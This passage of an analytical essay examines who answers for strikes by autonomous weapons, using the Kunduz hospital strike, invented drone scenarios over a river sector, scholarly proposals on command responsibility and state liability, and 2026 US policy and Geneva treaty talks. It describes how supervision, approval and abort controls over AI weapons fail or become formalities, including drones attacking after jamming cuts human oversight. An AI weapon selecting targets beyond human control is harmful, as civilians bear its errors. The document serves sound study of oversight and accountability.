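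Military discipline is the easiest route because a commander does not have to prove a war crime to remove an officer who has lost control of an operation. But the same institution usually investigates, decides and imposes the penalty, and it has a reputation to protect. Reprimands may end a career, as CENTCOM points out, but they do not give survivors a public trial.

To hold a person accountable by any of these routes, investigators need a record establishing that someone knew, or should have known, enough to prevent the harm and had a chance to act. At Kunduz they had one. The recording shows that the sensor operator found the correct building and that the navigator did not report it. The ground commander said he believed the convoy had halted under fire about 600 metres from its target, but the aircraft's video and tracking data showed it near the airfield. The case still ended in reprimands,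 even though few investigations of real strikes will have better evidence.

### When the weapon selected the target

In the invented river sector, autonomous drones attacked an ambulance and a tractor because both matched the profile "tracked vehicle". Investigators could quickly find the officer who chose the profile, and the choice would be in the drones' settings. The officer could have acted at any time before the 6 a.m. launch. The officer could also have easily foreseen that a farm might have a tracked tractor, so a disciplinary case for poor planning would be strong.

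A criminal case would be harder, because the officer did not intend to attack an ambulance and may never have thought about one. A prosecutor might argue that launching the drones with that profile was reckless. If a legal adviser had warned that the enemy used the same hull for ambulances, that warning would be the most important evidence.

Treating the drones as subordinates under command responsibility does not solve the problem, because a subordinate in this doctrine is a person who can commit a crime. A drone has no intentions, and a commander cannot punish it. The doctrine still applies to the people involved, so if the officer had committed a crime by launching the drones recklessly, the brigade commander might be liable for knowing about the plan and allowing it.

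With the crude profile, prosecution would be difficult, but it is clear who made the mistake. Suppose instead that the brigade had used a much better weapon, whose software had passed months of tests, and that the officer had set every sensible limit. Everyone had done their work carefully, but the weapon attacked a school bus and killed children because an unusual pattern of mud and shadow made the bus look like a troop carrier.

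The philosopher Robert Sparrow described this problem in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the claim that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then considers who that could be when a weapon is intelligent enough to make its own choices and learn from experience:

| Candidate | Sparrow's objection |
|---|---|
| The designers | They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and they cannot predict or control what it does after learning |
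| The commander | The more the weapon's own choices determine its targets, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it |
| The weapon | Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine |

If all three objections succeed, nobody is responsible and using the weapon is wrong. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not mature enough to bear full responsibility for their actions.

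Sparrow's argument is strongest against a weapon that keeps learning after launch, so that its behaviour drifts from what people tested. It is much weaker against the drones over the river, whose profile stayed as the officer set it. He also sets a high standard, which guided bombs may not meet. Nobody may be to blame when an unforeseeable fault sends a well-made bomb astray, yet few people conclude that all guided bombs are wrong to use. He needs to show that autonomous weapons would produce killings for which nobody is to blame more often, or in some morally different way. One possible difference is that the bomb fails to go where a person aimed it, whereas the autonomous weapon may work as designed and still select the wrong target.

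### Blaming the decision to launch

One reply to Sparrow is that deciding to use an unpredictable weapon is itself a human act. A commander who sends a weapon over a populated area, knowing that nobody can foresee what it will attack, takes a serious risk with other people's lives. The weapon's unpredictability is therefore evidence of the commander's recklessness rather than an excuse.

This works well when the danger is obvious, but less well when tests have shown that errors are rare. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target once in every 100 attacks on average. Over 100 independent attacks, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The force can therefore foresee that errors will happen, but no commander can know which attack will go wrong.

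The best person to question may then be whoever decided that an error rate of 1 per cent was acceptable. That person might have a good defence, such as that human crews made twice as many mistakes in the same conditions. But a court would be judging a policy about risk, not a decision to kill the children on a particular bus. People who think someone must answer for each death may find this unsatisfactory, although any force that uses artillery already makes decisions of the same kind.

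Recklessness also requires awareness of the risk, which may be hard to prove when knowledge is divided among several people. An engineer may know that the software performs badly in mud, while the officer who launches the weapon has read only its average score. Unless someone was required to pass the warning on, each can plausibly explain why they were not reckless.

### Miller's command-responsibility model

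Miller proposes using the duties of command to define how much control people need over an autonomous weapon. Commanders must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, limit at least the area and time in which it operates, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

He imagines an autonomous anti-tank weapon that raises false alarms slightly more often than a human would. A commander could restrict it to roads far from towns, use it when there is little civilian traffic, and put up roadblocks to keep people out. Closer to a town, the commander might have to add protected areas or human supervision. If the enemy could jam the link to a supervisor, the weapon would need instructions to stop attacking whenever it lost contact, unless unsupervised use was lawful there.

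After a wrongful strike, investigators could check whether the commander met these duties. If headquarters had given the commander a false account of the weapon's reliability, a more senior officer might face discipline for poor training. The commander could be liable too if the commander should have known the account was wrong. This approach suits cases where several people each had part of the relevant knowledge.

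Miller accepts that a careful commander might not be liable for an unforeseeable error. He argues that this can apply only the first time, because after that everyone has notice of the problem. A commander who kept using the weapon without an investigation would fail in a duty of command. He compares this with a satellite-guided bomb that unexpectedly misses its target. The miss may break no law, but the force must still find out why it happened.

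The comparison is useful, but "the first time" is harder to define for software than Miller suggests. A drone might mistake a tractor for a tank in June and a bus for a tank in November, for unrelated reasons. Whether those are two instances of one known problem or two unforeseeable errors depends on whether anyone can explain the first. Miller recognises the difficulty, and argues that if investigators cannot explain why the software acted as it did, commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. If many drones share the same software, an error could also cause many wrongful strikes at once the first time it occurs.

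Miller's model also has a legal difficulty, because command responsibility in criminal law depends on a subordinate's crime, and a weapon's unexpected action is not one. Miller mostly describes the commander's own failure to take precautions, train people or investigate. Such failures can be grounds for military discipline under existing rules, but a criminal conviction would need a separate offence that fits the conduct or a change in the law. The model gives armed forces a good list of duties to assign in advance, though it does not by itself make every breach a war crime.

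### Making the state pay

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, accepts in *War Torts* (2016) that an autonomous weapon may cause a serious violation for which no individual is criminally liable. She proposes that the state using the weapon pay for the harm without anyone having to prove fault. Many legal systems already treat dangerous activities this way. If a company damages a house while using explosives nearby, the owner may recover the cost even if the company took every precaution.

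In the school bus case, the families would not have to show that an engineer concealed a test result or that an officer was reckless. A state that expected to pay for errors would also have a reason to test its weapons and use them in safer places. The proposal handles errors by well-tested weapons better than the other replies do, because it does not depend on finding someone to blame.

The main limitation of compensation is that it does not establish whether a person acted wrongly, and relatives may want to know that more than they want money. A wealthy state might treat payment as a cost of using the weapon. At the rate of the Kunduz condolence payments, 42 deaths would cost $252,000, which is too little to change how a large armed force buys weapons. The families would still have to prove whose weapon killed their children, which could be difficult if several forces used similar drones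 in the same area.

States would also have to agree to the scheme, and those most likely to use these weapons would have to pay the most. Crootof's proposal is therefore a serious suggestion for what the law should be, but families cannot use it now. It could also work alongside criminal law, since a state could pay the families first and continue to investigate whether anyone had been reckless.

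### Many people, or one commander and a log

Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that human chains also obscure responsibility, and that a long one may obscure it more than a weapon would. When 16 people contribute to the destruction of a hospital, each has a smaller share of the blame and a reason to blame the others. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. If a single commander gave one order to a machine that logged everything it did, investigators would know where to start.

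In *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, Arthur Holland Michel warns that having more stages at which people can influence a weapon may make it harder to work out who is responsible, although diplomats often assume that every such stage adds to accountability. He also thinks that military accountability is already deeply imperfect, so new technology would not disrupt a working system.

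One of the changes Campbell approved after the Kunduz strike called for each headquarters to accept the risk that goes with its authority to approve operations, "as opposed to retaining the authority and delegating the risk to subordinate units". A force could apply that rule to an autonomous weapon by naming someone to accept its known error rate who is senior enough to refuse to field the weapon.

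The claim that AI would produce a single responsible commander is less convincing. That commander would depend on the engineers who trained the software, the testers who measured its errors, the officials who bought it and the officer who wrote the profile. The chain would have fewer people during the attack but perhaps more before it. Some would work for private companies, outside the military chain of command, and might deny responsibility, as Palantir did after Minab.

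A machine log would help, but it can leave out the kind of evidence that was most valuable at Kunduz, where the gunship's crew talked about their doubts. Investigators could hear that one person had found the right building and that another had not passed the information on. If software had compared the two buildings, its log might show scores of 81 per cent for one and 77 for the other. Those scores would not show why an officer had decided that such a small difference was enough. Even Filler, who values audit trails, says accountability still requires a human to answer for the consequences.

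Filler thinks any accountability gap comes from the choices of institutions, not from the technology. He compares a commander who uses AI weapons to a navy captain who is asleep when negligence causes the ship to collide with another. The navy may still remove the captain, because the captain is responsible for training the crew and organising the watch. The same approach would let an armed force remove a commander after an autonomous weapon made a serious error, without proving that the commander could have predicted that error.

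This is a good rule for deciding who should keep a command, but a poor one for criminal punishment. A captain can lose a ship without committing a crime. Courts that convicted commanders simply for being in charge would fill the responsibility gap by punishing people who might have done nothing wrong.

### When the nearest operator takes the blame

Investigators can also find someone to blame too easily, which is the opposite danger to an accountability gap. Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator with little control over a highly automated system may absorb the blame, protecting the system and its makers. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the attention fell on the pilots, although the aircraft's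 automation had helped create the situation they faced.

Holland Michel gives the more recent example of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which some people blamed the pilots for responding badly to technical failures they had no reason to expect. He argues that it is unreasonable to hold someone responsible for a machine's error that they could not have detected.

An officer who approves targets from a screen is in a similar position. The brigade commander who ticked a box after forty seconds would be easy to identify, because a log would record the exact time of the approval, but it might not record that headquarters had set a quota of approvals per hour or that the screen had no link to the original photographs. Senior officers could truthfully say that a human had approved the strike, so the requirement for human approval would protect them more than it protected civilians.

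The commander might still deserve some blame. Officers can refuse to approve an attack when they lack the time or evidence to judge it, and those who know they are only clicking "accept" have a duty to say so. But the people who designed the procedure, set the pace and ignored complaints had more power to change it. If an investigation looked no further than the last approval, the next officer would still have only forty seconds to decide.

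After the Kunduz strike, commanders disciplined a general and removed an officer from command as well as reviewing aircrew, so the case does not fit the simplest version of this worry. The navigator also had information that might have prevented the attack and did not pass it on. But investigators looked further back and found that the approval procedure had never required anyone to consult the no-strike list. By 28 October 2015, less than four weeks after the strike, both the allied headquarters in Kabul and the special operations command had changed their procedures to include the list. If investigators had examined only the crew's conduct in the last hour, later strikes could have been approved without anyone checking it.

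## Keeping checkpoints in AI weapons and testing them

A force that wants speed from an AI weapon can still keep some checkpoints before launch, during the mission and afterwards. Each has drawbacks, and people can keep completing any of them long after it has stopped affecting their decisions.

| Control | Cost in speed | Dependence on communications | How it can become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
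| Legal review and testing | Weeks to years before the weapon enters service, none in battle | None | Testers choose easy conditions, or nobody repeats the tests after a software update |
| Approval to field | Days to months | None | Officials have to justify refusing but not approving |
| Limits on target type, area, duration and number of attacks | Some planning time, and lost chances to attack outside the limits | None, unless someone wants to change them after launch | Planners copy the widest settings from the last mission |
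| Approval of each attack | Seconds to minutes per attack | A link with usable video for every attack | Approvers accept whatever appears |
| Supervision with power to abort | Almost none until the supervisor intervenes | A constant, fast link | One person watches too many weapons |
| Renewed approval when conditions change | Minutes at each renewal | A link at each renewal | Staff renew without looking at anything new |
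| Records | Very little | A link, if the weapon destroys itself on impact | Nobody reads them |

### Controls before launch

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. To review an AI weapon, lawyers need a description of the hardware and data on how often the software mistakes protected vehicles for targets, and in what weather. The drones in the invented river example might pass a review for open desert but fail one for farmland, so an approval that doesn't name the conditions is of little use to the officer who launches them.

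A weapon that makes no mistakes in testing may still make them in use. If it makes none in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A weapon with that error rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing all the trials without a mistake. After 300 faultless trials, testers can claim an error rate below about 1 per cent. They would need about 3,000 to claim one below 0.1 per cent.

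The total also doesn't show how the weapon performs in rare cases. If only five of the 300 trials included a muddy ambulance, five correct results would be compatible with a weapon that attacks 45 per cent of muddy ambulances. A reviewer should ask how many trials covered the difficult conditions, since the other 295 provide almost no evidence about them.

A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives some evidence of how US projects handle these questions. It covered one official from each of 10 Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether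 anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300, some of them at an early stage, cannot represent the whole department. But the division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, so the other projects are less likely to get much help.

A process for deciding whether to field a weapon can also favour approval. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of counter-drone weapons and sensors. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should complete a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Anyone who rejects a commander's request must sign an explanation, and if an approval authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office. The published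 summaries don't mention a similar duty to explain an approval.

This is defensible for equipment that shoots down drones, because delay leaves bases exposed and most of the weapons put few civilians at risk. According to the department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. The services also skip a repeat safety review only if no material change has created a new risk. The same procedure would be riskier for a weapon that hunts vehicles, since its software might change every month. Somebody would have to decide whether retraining the software on new pictures is a material change, and the people in a hurry to field the weapon would have a reason to say no.

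Who runs the tests matters for the same reason. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate bill that would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing. An organisation whose purpose is to field such weapons quickly would then help decide whether they work. The provision is only in the Senate's version, but if it passes, testers outside the command would be a valuable check.

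Once a weapon is in service, an officer can limit what it may attack, where and for how long. The officer can also limit the number of attacks, which restricts how far a mistake can spread. Suppose the drones at the farm could make only two attacks before someone inspected the results. If they chose two of the six vehicles at random, the expected number of wrongful attacks would fall from two to two-thirds, but they would still have a 60 per cent chance of hitting the ambulance, the tractor or both. The main benefit would come afterwards, when someone saw a burning tractor and corrected the target profile before the drones reached the next farm. The drawback is that at least two troop carriers would survive.

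A limit on attacks has to be low enough that it could be reached. In a sector with 60 enemy vehicles, a limit of 200 attacks would satisfy a regulation that requires a limit, but it would never stop an attack.

### Controls during the mission

Requiring a person to approve each attack lets that person look at the actual vehicle, but it also requires a working link when an enemy is most likely to jam one. Whether the approval is worth having also depends on how many targets the drones propose. If they propose 40 an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, the brigade needs four teams. With one team, it can keep the full check and let most of the targets wait, or it can cut each check to 90 seconds, which makes people more likely to agree with the computer. One inexpensive remedy is to have the approver say what the vehicle is before the software's label appears.

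Letting a supervisor abort attacks causes less delay than requiring approval for each one, because the weapon proceeds unless the supervisor steps in. But the supervisor may have very little time. For example, a drone might take ten seconds from choosing a target to hitting it. If the video arrives after one second, the supervisor needs six more to recognise an ambulance, and the abort command takes another second to reach the drone, two seconds are left. If a second drone chooses a target at the same moment and the supervisor checks the first drone's video first, the second check ends after 13 seconds, three seconds after the second drone has hit its target. A force could therefore time supervisors to find out how many drones one person can supervise.

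Commanders must also decide what the weapon does when it loses its link to the supervisor. If it holds fire, the enemy can disable it with a jammer. If it continues, nobody is supervising it once jamming begins, although the plan still lists a supervisor. A compromise is to let it continue only where a recent check found no civilians, and only for a few minutes.

Approvals become outdated during a long mission, so a force can require that they be renewed, either after a specified event, such as refugees appearing on a nearby road, or at fixed intervals. Renewal after an event works only if somebody notices the event. With hourly renewal, a brigade must reconsider even if no one has reported anything, and a six-hour mission requires six decisions instead of one. This helps only if the staff look at new information each time. An officer who renews an approval at nine o'clock using the eight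 o'clock pictures hasn't checked whether anything has changed in the past hour.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, S. Kate Devitt suggests that an autonomous platform's logbook could summarize uneventful hours and highlight change or ambiguity. Her example is the Bluebottle, an uncrewed vessel that patrols the ocean and switches to remote operation when it needs human help to avoid a collision. Such a logbook makes good use of operators' limited attention on a quiet sea, but it would leave a serious gap on an attack drone. If the drone's software misidentified an ambulance as a troop carrier with high confidence, it would not flag the case as ambiguous, so no operator would be alerted to the error.

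Keeping records takes little time, but a drone that explodes on its target may destroy its own records. It would have to transmit its images before impact, and jamming could prevent that. The brigade could instead send a second drone to film the attack and return. The record should also include which software version and settings the weapon used, and what its operators had been told about errors. These records can help future civilians only if someone with the authority to ground the weapon reads them.

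### Advance control directives and meaningful human command

Devitt proposes a more ambitious way to exercise judgement before launch, the advance control directive. She models it on advance care directives, in which patients set out the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would set out what an autonomous system may do in situations where people could not decide well at the time.

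She identifies three such situations. A person may have to take responsibility for many systems at once, for a system that acts too fast to follow, or for one so slow that nobody can stay attentive. She thinks careful reasoning cannot be sped up much, so commanders should do it without time pressure and with experts to consult.

Before signing a directive, commanders would do what she calls advance control planning, working with the system during development, simulations, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets and that people would answer for its use. Simulations would run at a speed suited to human thought. Commanders could slow down a fast system to examine each of its decisions, or speed up a long undersea patrol to see weeks of behaviour in an afternoon. For a swarm, they would see how results varied across many tests with different risks.

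For the river sector, a simulation might show the drones attacking an ambulance in one run out of thirty. The commander could then change the profile, shorten the mission or refuse to sign. That is much better than learning about the weapon from a brochure and an average score. The simulation would help only if its designers had thought to include muddy ambulances.

A commander's directive differs from a patient's in two ways. It puts other people at risk, while patients accept the consequences of their own directives. A doctor at the bedside can also notice that the patient's situation is not the one the directive describes, but no one on the river road has that role once the link to the drones is gone.

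Devitt proposes a method and does not claim to settle which attacks a directive should allow. She leaves the legal requirements, prohibitions and operational limits for each weapon to others, so a directive might be thorough or might be only a signature under the manufacturer's default settings.

The directives rest on the broader idea of "meaningful human command". Diplomats usually ask whether people have meaningful control over a weapon, which suggests that someone can intervene in what it does. Devitt asks instead whether a commander is responsible and accountable for how the force uses it, which doesn't require constant direct control. She contrasts this with the view of the ICRC, which wants effective supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

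The idea fits military practice well, because commanders already answer for soldiers whose individual shots they do not control. But commanders rely on those soldiers to report surprises, ask what an order means and refuse a criminal one. A commander whose weapon can do none of this needs to know far more before launch to deserve the same trust. If "command" required only a name on the order, any weapon would meet the standard.

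### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

A third proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would build legal authority into the software. *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes it for AI agents throughout the economy, from office software to autonomous weapons. The design is meant to address a weakness in existing technical standards, which can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly granted its authority. For example, a drone's log might prove that the launch code was correct without showing that the person who entered it had engagement authority.

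The design works roughly as follows:

1. A registry records each AI system as a legal object and ties it to an identified legal person.
2. The system receives a "smart legal instrument", a machine-readable document that sets out its authority and is cryptographically attached to it.
3. When the system proposes an act, software evaluates the act against the instrument, which can bring in the law in force at that moment.
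4. The software records its verdict.
5. Revoking the system's authority acts as a legal kill switch.

For defence, the design places an "Accountable Officer" in the chain of command and treats the mission plan as a smart legal instrument. This fits the Australian rule that officers stay accountable for the tasks they delegate.

The architecture could enforce some parts of the brigade's order well. Software can check whether a vehicle is inside the sector and whether noon has passed, and it could block an attack if the officer's authority had expired. It could also prevent a common administrative failure, in which headquarters withdraws a permission and one unit never hears about it. But the drone would need a communications link to receive the withdrawal, unless its authority expired automatically.

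Software can apply a legal rule correctly and still permit an unlawful attack if it has the wrong facts. Suppose an instrument contains the clause "do not attack medical vehicles", and the software checks it before each attack. If the camera system mislabelled an ambulance as a troop carrier, the software would find no violation, and the record would certify that the attack was lawful. If investigators trusted that certificate, it would be worse than having none. The design's stated open questions include empirical validation, and its stated limits include defence use, so it is better treated as a proposal for organising authority than as a proven safeguard.

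### US policy in 2026

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons is still Directive 3000.09, which requires reviewers to check that a weapon's design allows for "appropriate levels" of human judgement. The directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate, so the brigade could argue that choosing a target profile the night before was enough.

In January 2026, the department issued an AI strategy memo that aimed to make it an "'AI-first' warfighting force". Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* claims that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. That probably overstates the change to the formal rules. In June, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV described the requirement as current policy, and in September, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) still placed it in the directive.

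Both accounts could be accurate if the memo left the phrase out of its own description of responsible AI, because an omission in a strategy does not amend a directive. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, similarly said that the department's 2021 memo on responsible AI indicated what officials should do but was not an instruction. Human Rights Watch still has grounds for concern, because officials who hear that speed comes first may accept less human judgement even if the directive's wording stays the same.

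The Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The public cannot read it, but Bloomberg has reviewed it. A new chapter on the future of targeting states that a human initiates actions in current systems, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

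In the terms of the table above, this would move people from approving each attack to supervising attacks with the power to abort them. The same doctrine warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law and the rules of engagement. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but, according to Bloomberg, does not supply them.

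A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing the present and the doctrine's new chapter describes a possible future, so the two do not strictly contradict each other. But the assurance depends on which decisions count as critical, and the directive would permit weapons without a human in the loop.

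The guidelines might have come from an update to Directive 3000.09. President Trump ordered that update within 90 days, by 3 September, with a review every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A copy of the full text, titled *national security presidential memorandum 11*, calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

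The department had not released a revised directive by late September, according to IANS, and no report of one seems to have appeared by early December. The update may exist anyway, since the Pentagon kept the April doctrine from the public for two months and still has not released it. People outside the department can still hold it only to the 2023 text.

Meanwhile, the department is building a new command that would use such weapons. It plans to have the command partly operational by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Officials intended to send the President their choice of commander by 7 January. If the policy stays unsettled for much longer, that commander will help decide in practice how much human judgement is appropriate.

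Companies have tried to preserve a checkpoint through their contracts. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch recounts that in February 2026, Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the department signed an agreement with OpenAI that allows "any lawful use". A supplier's refusal can slow a government down, but only until a competitor offers something similar.

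### The Geneva talks

An international agreement could set minimum checkpoints for every force. An earlier draft of the text government experts were discussing in Geneva would have required people to review targets selected by AI. IANS, citing The Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia forced negotiators to remove that requirement in September. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the experts then agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

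A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended early on 21 November 2026, made the next decision. Supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate one, but the conference instead allowed two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal force remains undecided. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

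In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the draft's wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. However, the Swiss president of the conference also told reporters that some delegations had rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

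The main participants wanted quite different things:

- The United States largely prefers each state to impose its own controls under existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.
- Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate. Its delegation reportedly said in private that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.
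- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports.
- The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants binding rules that prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and that restrict the rest.

Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold treats the United States and Russia as joint opponents of a treaty. Diplomats quoted by The Guardian, as summarized by RBC-Ukraine, accused the Russians of stalling in bad faith but said the US delegation was looking for wording everyone could accept. Both accounts may be fair, since a delegation can oppose a treaty and still work hard for consensus on a non-binding text.

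The size of the pro-treaty majority is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny lists France and Germany among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, but RBC-Ukraine lists both among states favouring a non-binding agreement in November. A government can support negotiations and still want a weak agreement, so counting signatures may exaggerate support for firm rules.

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a binding protocol in 2028, as Russia blocked the mandate this year. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insists that the path to a binding instrument is still open. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must pursue it elsewhere, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That ban covers most countries, but neither the United States nor Russia has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same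 way could set a standard for many armies, but it might not add any checkpoints to the weapons of the United States and Russia, which both resisted a treaty in Geneva.

### A reviewer's test

A reviewer can examine one strike at a time, whatever rules apply. For each judgement the law requires, the reviewer identifies who made it, when, and on what information, and who could still have stopped the attack.

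We can try it on an invented strike. The brigade has sent better drones to the river sector. Their target profile includes the four added conditions described earlier, on shape, medical signs, distance from buildings and movement towards the river. The brigade commander has approved attacks along four kilometres of road from 08:00 to 10:00. A sergeant watches the video and can abort any attack.

At 08:40 the enemy jams the link, and the drones carry on as programmed. At 08:50 the four troop carriers leave the farm, followed by the ambulance, which has two patients inside and mud over its crosses. The drones destroy all five vehicles at 08:53.

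| Judgement | Who made it | When | On what information | Who could still have stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy troop carriers are lawful targets | The brigade commander, with legal advice | The evening before | The government had declared the enemy's forces hostile | The commander or the sergeant, until 08:40 |
| Each of these vehicles is a troop carrier, without special protection | Nobody. The software matched a profile | 08:52 | Camera images of five muddy hulls | Nobody |
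| The expected civilian harm is not excessive | The brigade commander, for the whole road | 07:30 | Drone video of an empty road | The commander or the sergeant, until 08:40 |
| The weapon and timing keep civilian harm as low as feasible | The brigade commander and a weapons specialist | 07:30 | Tests of the warhead and a map of buildings | The commander or the sergeant, until 08:40 |
| Nothing has changed that requires the force to cancel | Nobody | – | – | Nobody |

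This mission had a legal adviser, a careful profile, a small area, a time limit and a supervisor. But the table shows that nobody could stop the attack after 08:40, and the ambulance did not join the column until 08:50. A list of controls would not have shown that gap. In the human chain, the gunner saw the stretcher while the crew could still hold fire. A reviewer should always compare when someone could first have learned the decisive fact with when someone could last have acted on it.

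A defender of the drones might object to "nobody" in the second row and name the engineers and planners who chose the profile. The reviewer can accept that answer and then fill in the rest of the row. If the engineers tested the profile six months ago on 200 muddy ambulances and it rejected nearly all of them, they made a relevant judgement in advance, and the strike may have been a rare error. If they tested it only on clean vehicles, naming them does not show that anyone made that judgement. Whether any of them is liable is a separate question.

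The information column also guards against the easiest cheat, which is writing "brigade commander" in every row because the commander approved the mission. The reviewer can confirm from the log that the commander knew nothing about these five vehicles at 07:30. The reviewer should also ask who decided that the drones would keep attacking without a link. An instruction to hold fire would have saved the ambulance but might have let the carriers reach the river. Somebody should have weighed those risks before launch and recorded the reasons for the decision in the file.

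Staff can complete the same table before a mission, using the people and times they expect. If the second row is still blank, they can require the sergeant to approve each attack. Alternatively, they can limit the drones to attacking tanks, since the enemy does not build ambulances on tank hulls, or assign the road to the missile crew on the hill instead.
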